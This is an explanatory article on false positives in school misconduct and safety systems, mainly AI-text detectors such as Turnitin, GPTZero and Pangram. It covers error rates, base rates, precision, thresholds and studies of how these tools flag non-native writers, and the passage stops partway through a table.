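# When schools treat automated AI flags as facts: false positives in safety and misconduct systems

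## What an automated flag is and what its error rate means

Schools and universities use software to look for cheating and danger. It compares essays with earlier texts, monitors students by webcam during exams, scans their messages, and searches camera images for guns. When the software detects a pattern it was designed to find, it raises a flag, an automated alert of possible misconduct or danger. A flag is a guess, and some share of these guesses are wrong. Schools sometimes treat a wrong flag as fact, and a student then fails a course or faces the police over something that never happened.

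Five kinds of system produce these flags. Text checkers include plagiarism software, which reports the share of a text that matches existing sources (a similarity score), and AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) wrote the text. Exam-monitoring software looks for suspicious behaviour in video or activity logs from a test. Media detectors judge whether an image or recording is synthetic media (made or altered by AI), such as a deepfake. Message monitoring scans students' accounts and documents for signs of threats, self-harm or other risks. Weapon detection searches for guns, usually in security camera images.

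### From input to consequence

All five follow much the same steps, and the simplest example is an essay. The student uploads the essay, which is the input. The detector gives the text a score, a number that should rise as the text looks more like machine writing. If the score is above a threshold set by the maker, or sometimes the school, a flag appears on the instructor's screen. There may then be human review, in which a person checks the flag before anyone acts on it. Finally, somebody makes a decision, and the consequence may be a conversation after class or a mark of zero.

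A school camera system flags objects in video frames, and a reviewer may have only seconds to decide whether to send police. Officers can be on their way before anyone has established what the object was.

A finding is a conclusion about what happened, which a responsible person or body reaches after weighing evidence. To get from a flag to a finding, they normally need corroboration (evidence for the accusation that does not come from the detector) and a standard of proof (a rule for how sure they must be before finding against someone). Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, separates four claims, each stronger than the one before: the text resembles machine writing, a machine produced it, this student used the machine, and the student broke the rules by doing so. A detector can provide evidence about the first claim and, if its makers tested it well, the second. It has no information about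 what the student did or what the assignment allowed. A student can write an essay and still have used forbidden help, or can use a permitted grammar tool that leaves traces throughout the prose. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* advises instructors that the detector from Turnitin, the plagiarism-software company, "provides information, not an indictment".

### Error rates and precision

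A false positive is a flag on something innocent. A false negative is a real case that the software misses. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that the software flags, and the detection rate is the share of real cases that it flags.

Both rates describe how the software performs on items whose true status is already known. An instructor with a flag does not know whether it is correct, so she needs the precision, the share of flags that are correct. No vendor can promise her a figure for it, because precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all checked items that are real cases, which differs from one school or assignment to the next.

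A false-positive rate varies with the tool, its threshold and the kind of text, so a quoted rate means little without all three. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on the same collection of academic manuscripts, written by non-native English speakers before ChatGPT became common. The false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%.

Bayes' rule connects these quantities. In plain words: work out how many correct flags to expect, work out how many false ones, and divide the correct flags by the total. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

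$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \, d}{b \, d + (1-b) \, f}$$

If 1,000 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, a detector that catches 80% of those flags 800. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 90 of the 9,000 human-written essays, so 800 of its 890 flags are correct. The table shows the results for other numbers.

| AI-written essays in 10,000 | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
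|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 800 | about 2 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 800 | 90 | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | about 45% |

The bottom row uses the same detector as the 90% row, but fewer students cheat, so more than half the flags are for honest work. In Schnell's more extreme example, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI essays and 95% of human ones has a precision of 16% when one essay in a hundred is AI-written, and 95% when half of them are.

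Precision also falls when the detection rate falls. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) put AI-rewritten abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that disguises machine text, and two commercial detectors then flagged fewer than 4% of them. If every cheat in the first example used such a program, the detector would catch 40 essays instead of 800 and still flag 90 honest ones, so its precision would drop from 90% to 31%.

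People often confuse a detector's false-positive rate, the share of human texts it flags, with its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The detector Pangram advertises a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, which means that it flags one human text in 10,000. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, veryfineprint, a blogger who runs a community for readers of romance novels, took the rate to mean that a flagged text has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being human. In the essay example, where 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, a detector with that rate would make one false flag for every 80 correct ones. That is an excellent result, but the chance that a flagged essay is human is still more than a hundred times higher than the blogger thought.

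Where AI use is common and the detector is good, precision can be very high. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on the essays of nearly 7,500 applicants to an American master's programme that bans AI help. Its most confident "AI" verdicts covered at most 0.3% of essays in each of the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had any real influence, and 29.4% in 2025. If the false positive rate was still at most 0.3% in 2025, no more than about one in a hundred of that year's flags was false. An admissions officer there could trust most flags as statements about the text, but could not tell from a flag alone whether it was one of the false ones.

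### Small rates and large numbers

Turnitin released an AI-text detector in April 2023 and claimed a false-positive rate of 1%. It gave customers less than 24 hours' notice and at first no way to switch the detector off. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) applies that rate to the 75,000 papers the Tennessee university had submitted to Turnitin in 2022, and estimates that the tool could have falsely labeled about 750 of them as AI-written. The university disabled the detector on August 16, 2023. It also cited the lack of a detailed account from Turnitin of how the detector worked, research finding that such tools flag non-native English writers more often, privacy concerns about other vendors' products, and doubt that detection was possible at all.

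The 750 was a projection from the company's own rate, not a count of wronged students at Vanderbilt. It was a fair projection for its year. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so humans must have written almost all those papers, and nearly every flag on them would have been false. But the projection uses a 2023 error rate. Pangram's current model wrongly flags 0.0041% of human documents by Pangram's own benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. At that rate, the same 75,000 papers would yield about three false flags.

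A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each essay. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a student who submits 30 honest essays over a degree has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of never being flagged, and therefore a 26% chance of at least one false flag.

That calculation assumes that errors are independent from one essay to the next, which they are not, because the same student writes all thirty. If a plain vocabulary or tidy paragraphs trigger the detector once, they may well do so again. In the extreme case, the detector falsely flags every essay by 1% of students and none by the other 99%. The average is still 0.3 false flags per student, but 1% of students receive all of them.

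The admissions data allow a rough check on how much real errors cluster. Applicants to that programme submit five essays each. In the 2022 cycle, when the deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.8% of essays, counting its "mixed" verdicts as flags, and at least one essay from 11.9% of applicants. If the errors had been independent, about 13% of applicants would have had at least one essay flagged. The gap was similarly small in the two earlier cycles. Errors on these essays therefore clustered only a little, and a figure like the 26% is a decent average. Clustering can be stronger elsewhere. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when detectors were run over millions of web pages, false positives bunched together on particular sites, apparently because page templates triggered them. Similarly, when an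 instructor sees a second flag on the same student, one habit of style may have caused both.

The numbers are even larger for cameras. Suppose, for illustration, that a school system has 9,500 cameras and its gun-detection software gives one false alert per camera every 1,000 days. If the software examines ten frames a second, it makes one mistake in 864 million frames. Even at that very low rate, the system produces 9.5 false alerts a day, or about 3,470 a year. If five visible guns pass in front of the cameras that year and the software catches them all, roughly one alert in 700 is real.

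No school could send police to all of those alerts, so a person reviews each one before passing it on. If that review stops 99% of the false alerts, about 35 a year still get through, or roughly one every ten days, along with the five real guns. Seven out of eight alerts that reach the school or the police are therefore still false. The example also optimistically assumes that reviewers miss no real guns and resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

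### Where to put the threshold

Raising the threshold for a flag reduces the number of innocent items flagged, but the system also misses more real cases. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) shows how builders of a detector make this choice. Their software looks for AI-written passages in mathematical papers. To set the threshold, they scored about 350,000 passages that people had written by 2020. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is set so that about 350 of those passages score above it; for 0.01%, about 35 do. At the 0.1% setting, the detector caught 92% of the proofs and 93% of the prose that leading AI models had written. At the 0.01% setting, with a tenth as many false positives, it still caught more than 82% of AI-written passages.

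Huang and colleagues also tested Pangram 4 on proofs, a kind of text on which its makers had not evaluated it. With its default labels, it caught 32.4% of the AI-written proofs. When the researchers moved the cut-off to allow one false positive in a thousand, it caught 65.6%. The software could distinguish many more AI-written proofs than it labelled, but its default setting left them unflagged to protect human authors.

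The effect of moving a detector's threshold depends on how many texts score near it. When Karr and colleagues raised the threshold for Pangram's earlier version 3.2 from 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of AI rewrites it missed rose only from 10.5% to 13.8%, because few texts scored in the middle. The choice of which verdicts count as flags can matter more. On the 2022 admissions essays, Pangram's false-positive rate was 0.1% when only "AI" verdicts counted and 2.8% when "mixed" verdicts were included.

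Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution first decide the highest rate of false accusations it will accept, which they call a policy cap, and then choose the cut-off. Under a cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only tool they tested that did not lose accuracy. A school may reasonably choose different cut-offs for different dangers. It can set a high one for an AI-text detector because a missed AI essay does limited harm. For cameras that look for guns, a lower cut-off produces more false alerts but reduces the risk of missing a gun, which could lead to deaths.

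A detector's false-positive rate in use can be higher than the rate it was set to give. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of Pangram's free, open model to give 1% false positives on a standard collection of human English text. On web pages from before 2022, the rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. Pangram's commercial model flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages sampled from the same period. A school that wants to know its own false-positive rate has to run the detector on work it knows its own students wrote without AI.

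### What "98% AI" means

Schnell writes that the number in a flag such as "98% AI-generated" may be a raw score scaled to look like a percentage, a ranking against a reference collection, or the estimated share of sentences that look machine-made. An instructor will naturally read it as a 98% chance that the student cheated. A similarity score of 98% measures how much of the text matches known sources. GPTZero, as Isley and colleagues describe it, does estimate the probability that a text is human, AI-written or mixed, and it attaches a level of confidence to the most likely label.

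Even if 98% is a sound probability, it depends on how common AI-written texts were in the collection the maker used to adjust the scores. If half the texts in that collection were AI-written, 98% means that this text is 49 times as likely to have come from a machine as from a person. In a class where one essay in ten is AI-written, the same evidence supports a probability of about 84%, and where one in a hundred is, about 33%. Each of these figures is only a probability about the source of some words. Deciding whether there was misconduct also requires looking at what the student did and what the assignment's rules allowed.

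### When two detectors agree

Instructors who distrust one detector often paste the essay into another. How much that helps depends on whether the two detectors make mistakes on the same essays.

In the first essay example, the odds that an essay is AI-written start at 1 to 9. A flag from a detector that flags 80% of AI essays and 1% of honest ones multiplies those odds by 80, giving 80 to 9, or a probability of about 90%. A flag from a second detector with the same rates would multiply the odds by 80 again and raise the probability to about 99.9%, but only if the two detectors' errors are independent. If both always flag the same honest essays, the second flag adds no evidence that the essay is AI-written.

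Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which AI detectors made the same mistakes. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, a detector flagged 61.3% of the essays, and all seven flagged the same 18. If the errors had been independent at that average rate, all seven would have flagged at most about three of the same essays. The 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, meaning a language model could easily predict their wording, and several early detectors relied on that signal directly or indirectly. Seven flags would have seemed conclusive evidence against a student, even though the detectors were responding to simple English.

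Newer evidence is somewhat more favourable to seeking a second opinion from another detector. Visokay and colleagues compared Pangram's open model with Binoculars, which works on a quite different principle, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent, so agreement between them on those pages would have been additional evidence. But templates seem to have caused many of the open model's errors, and essays have no templates, so the result may not apply in a classroom. A second detector from the same maker adds less evidence. Pangram's commercial model missed 36% of the AI texts that the open model had missed, but only 4% of those the open model had caught. The researchers left the commercial model out of their main estimate to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

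If two detectors make entirely independent errors, their agreement can strengthen the case that a machine shaped the wording. But both examine the same finished text, so a finding still requires separate corroboration, which notes, drafts or a conversation with the student might provide.

### Honest writing that looks like machine writing

Two papers from 2026 argue on mathematical grounds that no improvement in detectors can abolish false positives. Schnell begins with a simplified world in which every human text is a draw from one lottery and every AI text a draw from another. Some texts could come out of either. Given such a text, even an ideal detector, one that knows both lotteries perfectly, can do no more than bet on the likelier source. If human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest average error that any detector can reach is

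$$R_{\text{best}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - TV)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance between the two lotteries. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. A detector can be perfect only when TV is 1.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, adds that a university faces many human lotteries at once. Each student writes in their own way, and whoever checks a single essay does not know that student's way of writing. The argument rests on one inequality: the rates at which a detector flags two sources can differ by no more than the TV distance between them. So if a student's writing lies within a distance δ of AI output, and the detector catches a share β of AI texts, it must flag that student's honest work at a rate of at least β − δ. If a share π of all students write like that, the average false-positive rate obeys

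$$\text{false-positive rate} \;\geq\; \pi\,(\beta - \delta)$$

In Garland's example, the writing of 10% of students is within a distance of 0.05 of AI text, and the detector catches 80% of AI text. The overall false-positive rate is then at least 7.5%. If 10,000 students each hand in one honest essay, that rate means about 750 false accusations.

The inequality is valid only under certain conditions. The detector is given one document, without drafts or earlier work by the student. The AI model stays fixed, and every text is either wholly human or wholly AI-written. The theorem does not apply when a university gathers evidence beyond the finished essay, as Garland recommends. Above all, nobody has measured π or δ, and Garland presents the figures as an illustration.

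These figures are demanding. A distance of 0.05 means that an ideal judge, shown one text that is equally likely to be the student's or the machine's, would name the right source 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Garland finds it plausible that a tenth of students write this much like the machine, partly because the 2023 detectors flagged so many essays by non-native speakers. Overlap makes false positives unavoidable, but false positives don't by themselves show overlap, because a bad detector can also produce them. On the manuscripts Park and colleagues tested, results ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the tool.

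The best current tools make far fewer errors than the example implies. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose AI models on 24 public collections of texts, including student essays, news and fiction. One of the researchers works for Pangram. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught about 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Epoch AI, a research group, found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero on 495 human passages, but a third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19. The passages came from only 99 authors, so they are weaker evidence than 495 passages by different authors would be.

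Garland's inequality also limits how much overlap there can be, given these results. A detector that flagged none of 9,687 texts could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.03%. At that rate, with a detection rate of 97% and the same distance of 0.05, at most about 3 in 10,000 writers could be in the overlap, compared with one in ten in the example. Isley and colleagues also found no sign, in real admissions essays, that their detector wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken English-language tests, more often than others. These measurements contradict the overlap argument's claim that any useful detector must frequently accuse honest students falsely, but they are consistent with its weaker claim that the false-positive rate can never be exactly zero.

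Desai and colleagues' figure describes clean English prose, because they left out every text that was not in English, along with old web pages that had picked up machine-written or machine-translated material. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025), written for Pangram, advises against screening very short or formulaic text, where one would expect people and machines to produce the same words. Average rates also don't show how errors are spread among students. A false-positive rate of 0.01% could mean that every student runs a tiny risk, or that one student in 10,000 is flagged on every essay. Under Garland's second inequality, if no student may face a false-positive rate above some limit, the detection rate cannot exceed that limit plus the distance between AI text and the writing of the student who writes most like a machine. One such student is enough to restrict detection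 this way, and benchmark averages would not reveal that the student exists. If the limit is 1% and that student's distance is 0.05, a detector could catch no more than 6% of AI text.

The larger overlap today is text that a person wrote and a machine then polished. Desai and colleagues count any such text as AI prose, however light the edit; in one of their collections, the lightest version changes a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies the label "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing. The two definitions lead to different labels so often that the researchers did not score Pangram on this category. Karr and colleagues found that neither Pangram 3.2 nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model rewrote the same abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. The instructions asked for more than corrected grammar,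 so some universities would forbid that sort of help and others would allow it. The same flags would therefore be correct detections at a university that bans such polishing and false positives at one that permits it.

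## Detectors of copied and AI-written text

Plagiarism software, the older kind of text checker, compares a student's paper with existing texts. Turnitin's database holds billions of web pages, thousands of journals and other publications, and papers that students submitted earlier. The software highlights each passage that matches something in the database, shows the instructor the source, and adds up the matches to give a similarity score.

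Turnitin calls its result "a Similarity score, not a plagiarism score" and leaves the judgment about plagiarism to the instructor. The software matches words, and honest papers share many words with other documents. A correct quotation matches its source, a bibliography entry matches other papers that cite the same work, and a stock phrase such as "the results of this study suggest that" may match thousands of documents. These matches raise the score unless instructors set the software to exclude quotations, bibliographies and very short matches.

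The examples in Turnitin's guide for instructors show how misleading a similarity score can be. One student copies a block of text from a website and scores 20%, while a classmate who quotes several sources properly scores 22%. A qualitative study with many quotations and a long bibliography scores 53%, which is over the limit at the student's institution. A student who has already submitted a draft scores 100% on the final version. Eric submits a copy of his classmate Jane's paper before she does, and he scores 25% while she scores 100%.

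An instructor can resolve most of these cases by opening the matches and seeing that the passage is in quotation marks, or that the source of the 100% match is the student's own draft. Whether two passages share the same words is usually clear, so the instructor only has to decide what the match means. Turnitin advises deciding only after carefully checking both the paper and the sources.

A language model composes new sentences, so an instructor usually has no original to compare with an essay flagged as AI-written. Turnitin's AI report highlights suspect sentences but does not link them to any outside source. To check the flag, the instructor has to look for other evidence, such as the student's drafts.

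### How AI-text detectors work

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and then picking one, usually one of the likelier ones. A detector can use the same estimates to measure how predictable an existing text is. It goes through the essay and records the probability that a model gives to each word, based on the words before it. If those probabilities are $p_1$ to $p_N$, the perplexity of the text is

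$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity is 4, and if the probability is one in fifty, the perplexity is 50. The simplest detectors flag a text when its perplexity, or a similar statistic, is low enough.

But people also write predictable text, especially in formal genres. Park and colleagues tested four detectors that use word statistics of this kind on academic manuscripts from before ChatGPT. At their default settings, all four falsely flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts.

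Some detectors also measure how much predictability varies between sentences, often called burstiness. Suppose the three sentences of one paragraph have perplexities of 12, 55 and 20, and those of another have 27, 29 and 31. Both average 29, but the first paragraph mixes routine sentences with a surprising one, as human writing tends to. The evenness of the second counts towards a flag, although a careful lab report written by a person may be just as even.

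Likelihood-ratio methods deal with a different weakness of perplexity, which is that an odd subject produces odd words whoever does the writing. A chatbot's essay on medieval beekeeping law will have a high perplexity and may pass as human. Binoculars, one of the detectors that Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, used for comparison, corrects for this with two language models, A and B:

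$$\text{score} = \frac{\ln(\text{perplexity of the text under A})}{\ln(\text{cross-perplexity of A and B})}$$

The cross-perplexity measures how improbable model B's predictions are, on average, according to model A. In the beekeeping essay, perplexity and cross-perplexity are both high, so their ratio stays low and the detector can still flag the text. A human author's words tend to be less probable according to A than B's predictions are, which raises the ratio.

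Binoculars falsely flagged 0.0% of Park and colleagues' manuscripts, but a detector can get the same result by flagging almost nothing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested Binoculars and three other free detectors on scientific abstracts that 23 AI models had rewritten. For every model, the detectors missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites.

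Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin use trained classifiers. Developers give a neural network a large collection of texts labelled as human-written or AI-written and adjust it until its outputs fit the labels. They don't specify which features it should use. Pangram's developers also search for human texts that the classifier wrongly labels as AI-written, and use them in further rounds of training.

A classifier's accuracy depends on the examples it was trained on. One free classifier, trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019, falsely flagged 93.1% of Park and colleagues' manuscripts. Even a good classifier's verdicts are hard to explain. Turnitin says its own detector's predictions "may not always be explainable in simple feature-by-feature terms", so a student who asks why a sentence was flagged may get no answer.

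The best classifiers seem to respond mainly to the writing style of chatbots. Companies first train a base model, which can only continue a text, and then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave both versions of various models the same human-written openings to continue. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models', although both were machine-written. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Detecting this style is sensible, since students mostly use assistants, but a flag is only indirect evidence that a machine wrote the text.

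A detector can go out of date because that style changes. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on rewrites of older abstracts, with thresholds that allowed a 1% false-positive rate. A detector trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. One trained only on rewrites by earlier models from the same company still caught more than 85% of the rewrites by 18 of 20 new models. For the other two, whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors, it caught 26.6% and 3.8%.

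When the researchers ran 23 specialised detectors and counted an abstract as AI-written if any of them flagged it, they caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models kept false positives at 0.8% but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites. Turnitin's current list of models that its English detector can recognise includes none released after March 2026. The detector may well catch newer ones, but the list is not evidence that it does.

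### What "mixed" means

Many tools return a label as well as a score, and GPTZero and some versions of Pangram have a "mixed" label. Pangram divides a text into segments, scores each one, and combines the results into a verdict on the whole text.

The label "mixed" is meant for text that is partly human and partly machine-written, but it can also include doubtful cases. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of Pangram, whose labels included "possibly AI" and "likely AI", and counted both as "mixed". An instructor who takes "mixed" to mean that the student used AI for part of the text may be reading too much into the label.

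The same researchers, two of whom work for Pangram, compared its verdicts with GPTZero's on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. The verdicts differed on 118 articles, even though the researchers counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI. In 108 of those cases, Pangram's verdict was AI and GPTZero's was human. The researchers did not know which articles were really AI-written, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

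### Turnitin's own figures

Turnitin's AI percentage, unlike GPTZero's probabilities, is the share of evaluated sentences that the software labels as AI. The software first excludes headings, lists, references, tables and code, and it needs at least 300 words of remaining prose. It then scores each sentence from 0 to 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and labels the sentence AI if the score exceeds a threshold. If 15 of 60 sentences exceed the threshold, the instructor sees 25%.

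Turnitin's AI detector shows an asterisk, with no number or highlights, for results from 1% to 19%, because the company's tests found more false positives in that range. If 11 of a document's 60 sentences score above the detector's threshold, for example, the result is 18%, and the instructor sees only the asterisk. Turnitin introduced the asterisk in 2023, soon after releasing the detector. At the same time, it raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300 and changed how it handled the first and last sentences of a document, where false positives were more common.

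Turnitin says it aims for a false-positive rate under 1% "for documents with over 20% of AI writing". A fully human document contains no AI writing, so the 20% must refer to the detector's result, meaning that fewer than one in 100 human documents should score above 20%. Before each new release, Turnitin tests the detector on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. To keep false positives low, the company accepts that it will miss some AI text, and it says a document scored at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing.

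AI flags on single sentences are less reliable than flags on whole documents. In 2023, Turnitin acknowledged a false-positive rate of about 4% for sentences, according to the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. In October 2026, Turnitin changed its model to improve accuracy where human and AI text meet. It warns that a short document containing both may be flagged as entirely AI-written, and that text that is repetitive or varies little in structure is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

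Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* tells instructors that the result should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". The company has held this position since it launched the detector. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) quotes Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, as saying that "behind each false positive instance is a real student".

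Turnitin's test used a large and suitable sample of 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT. But Turnitin ran the test itself and has published only an upper limit on the average false positive rate, which does not show how much higher the rate is for some kinds of writers. The independent studies described below tested other detectors.

### Measured error rates

The best-known result against AI detectors is still from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. Seven detectors falsely flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, a standard English exam. Anh Do, in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, notes that the same tools were far more accurate on essays by American pupils writing in their first language. Turnitin's detector was not among the seven, and the University of Melbourne fairly complains in *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* that much of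 the debate about false positives has concerned other products.

Commercial detectors did far better in 2025 than in 2023. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. With the threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.11% and GPTZero flagged 0.71%. Depending on the model, Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, GPTZero missed 0.3% to 2.9% and Originality.ai missed up to 37%. The old GPT-2 classifier flagged 95% of the human passages, so a teacher who picked a free tool in 2025 could still get worse results than in 2023.

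Half of the passages came from novels published before 2000, and the rest were news stories, blog posts, reviews and résumés. None were student essays. Very short texts were harder to classify. Among passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram falsely flagged 2.5% in the worst category and GPTZero 3.3%, although there were only 160 such passages in all.

The admissions study by Isley and colleagues, from Harvard and New York University, is more relevant to universities because applicants wrote the essays for a real purpose. The researchers counted every flag from the 2020 to 2022 cycles as a false positive, since ChatGPT could not yet have had much effect. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly false positive rates.

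| What counts as a flag | Essays falsely flagged | Applicants with at least one false flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

An admissions office that acted only on Pangram's "AI" label would have wrongly suspected at most one applicant in 200. Acting on the "mixed" label as well would have raised that to between one in 16 and one in eight. By 2025, 56% of applicants had at least one essay with GPTZero's strictest label, and 46% had at least one that Pangram labeled "AI".

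Before their final run, the researchers removed page headers, copies of the essay question and formatting left over from file conversion. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays (2.7%), including 865 that went from AI to non-AI. Nobody knows how many of those 865 were written by humans. Still, a school that runs whole files through a detector, with the assignment question pasted at the top, could get flags that the student's own sentences would not have caused.

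In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, the detector Pangram rarely flagged human writing but often missed AI rewrites. It falsely flagged one of 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 (0.02%), though statistically the true rate could be as high as 0.11%. When AI models rewrote such abstracts, Pangram labelled 6.5% of the rewrites as fully human for the model it detected best and 79.8% for the one it detected worst. It missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences.

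These misses seem inconsistent with the detection rate of about 97% that Desai and colleagues measured for Pangram, but the studies used different versions, and Pangram has since retired the one that Nakajima and Mizuno tested. The texts also differed. Each model had condensed a real abstract to its key points and then expanded them, so every rewrite kept a scientist's content. An instructor can't use either number to predict what share of cheating a detector will catch in her own class. Detectors also mostly miss deliberately disguised text, though some do better than others.

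### Do detectors disadvantage non-native writers?

The low perplexity of simple English is a plausible explanation for Liang and colleagues' result, since people who write carefully in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns. But the exam candidates and the American pupils wrote about different things and differed in more than their first language, so it is hard to say how much of the gap was due to language.

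Park and colleagues held the author and the content constant. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers from a professional editing service, each in two versions, before and after a native speaker edited it. One of the researchers works for the service. If detectors penalise non-native English, professional editing should lower their false-positive rates.

Editing reduced false positives for some detectors but not for others. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, it lowered the false-positive rate of one classifier, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. It raised the rate of Fast-DetectGPT, which compares a text's probability with that of alternative wordings, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Several detectors hardly changed because they already flagged nearly everything or nearly nothing. These data therefore show no general penalty for unpolished English, and with some tools an author who pays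 for a good editor is more likely to be falsely flagged. The study did not test Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram.

The admissions study found no sign that GPTZero produced extra false flags for international applicants or people who had taken English tests, which is somewhat reassuring. However, it reports this in a footnote without separate figures. Applicants to a competitive programme also have months to revise their essays and probably write better English than the average exam candidate.

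The 61.3% figure should therefore no longer serve as an estimate of how often current commercial detectors wrongly flag non-native writers, though it remains a good reason to distrust a free tool of unknown design. To settle the question for schools, researchers would need to test current commercial detectors on essays that language learners wrote in class and break down the results by proficiency. The studies above come close to this but don't quite do it.

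### How well people recognise AI writing

When a school stops using a detector, its readers still form suspicions about AI use, and Isley and colleagues tested how accurate those suspicions are. Five admissions officers from the programme read up to 100 essays from 2023 and 2024 and rated each on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". GPTZero had classified half of the essays as human and half as AI.

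Given one essay that GPTZero had classified as AI-written and one it had classified as human-written, the officers would have rated the first as more machine-like about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Of the essays they placed on the AI side of the scale, GPTZero had classified 67.8% as AI. If GPTZero was right, people had written about a third of the essays the officers suspected. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. Nobody knew for certain who had written the essays, so the test measures agreement with GPTZero, but the detector's record on the older essays suggests that its labels were mostly correct.

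The officers also gave lower quality marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for other measures of quality. Something similar may have happened in real admissions. The programme used no detector in 2023 and 2024, but each essay that GPTZero later flagged was associated with a drop of 1.5 percentage points in the applicant's chance of admission, after adjustment for about 400 characteristics. When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the drop was 2.6 points. Unmeasured differences between applicants could account for part of this. If the readers' suspicions were the cause, some honest applicants were probably penalised too, with no flag on record to dispute.

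Practice appears to help people recognize AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that people who often use ChatGPT for their own writing can identify AI text accurately. A department cannot assume that its instructors have this experience.

### AI-assisted editing

The hardest cases are texts written partly by a student and partly by a chatbot. For example, a student drafts an essay, asks a chatbot to improve it, and submits the result. The ideas and structure may be entirely the student's, even though the chatbot wrote most of the sentences.

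Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested detectors on such texts. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, some from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. An AI model then produced three versions of each. The first was an edit to improve the prose, made from the abstract alone. The second was the same kind of edit made with access to the full article as well, and the third was a new abstract written from the article alone. The table shows the share of texts that each detector flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

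| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
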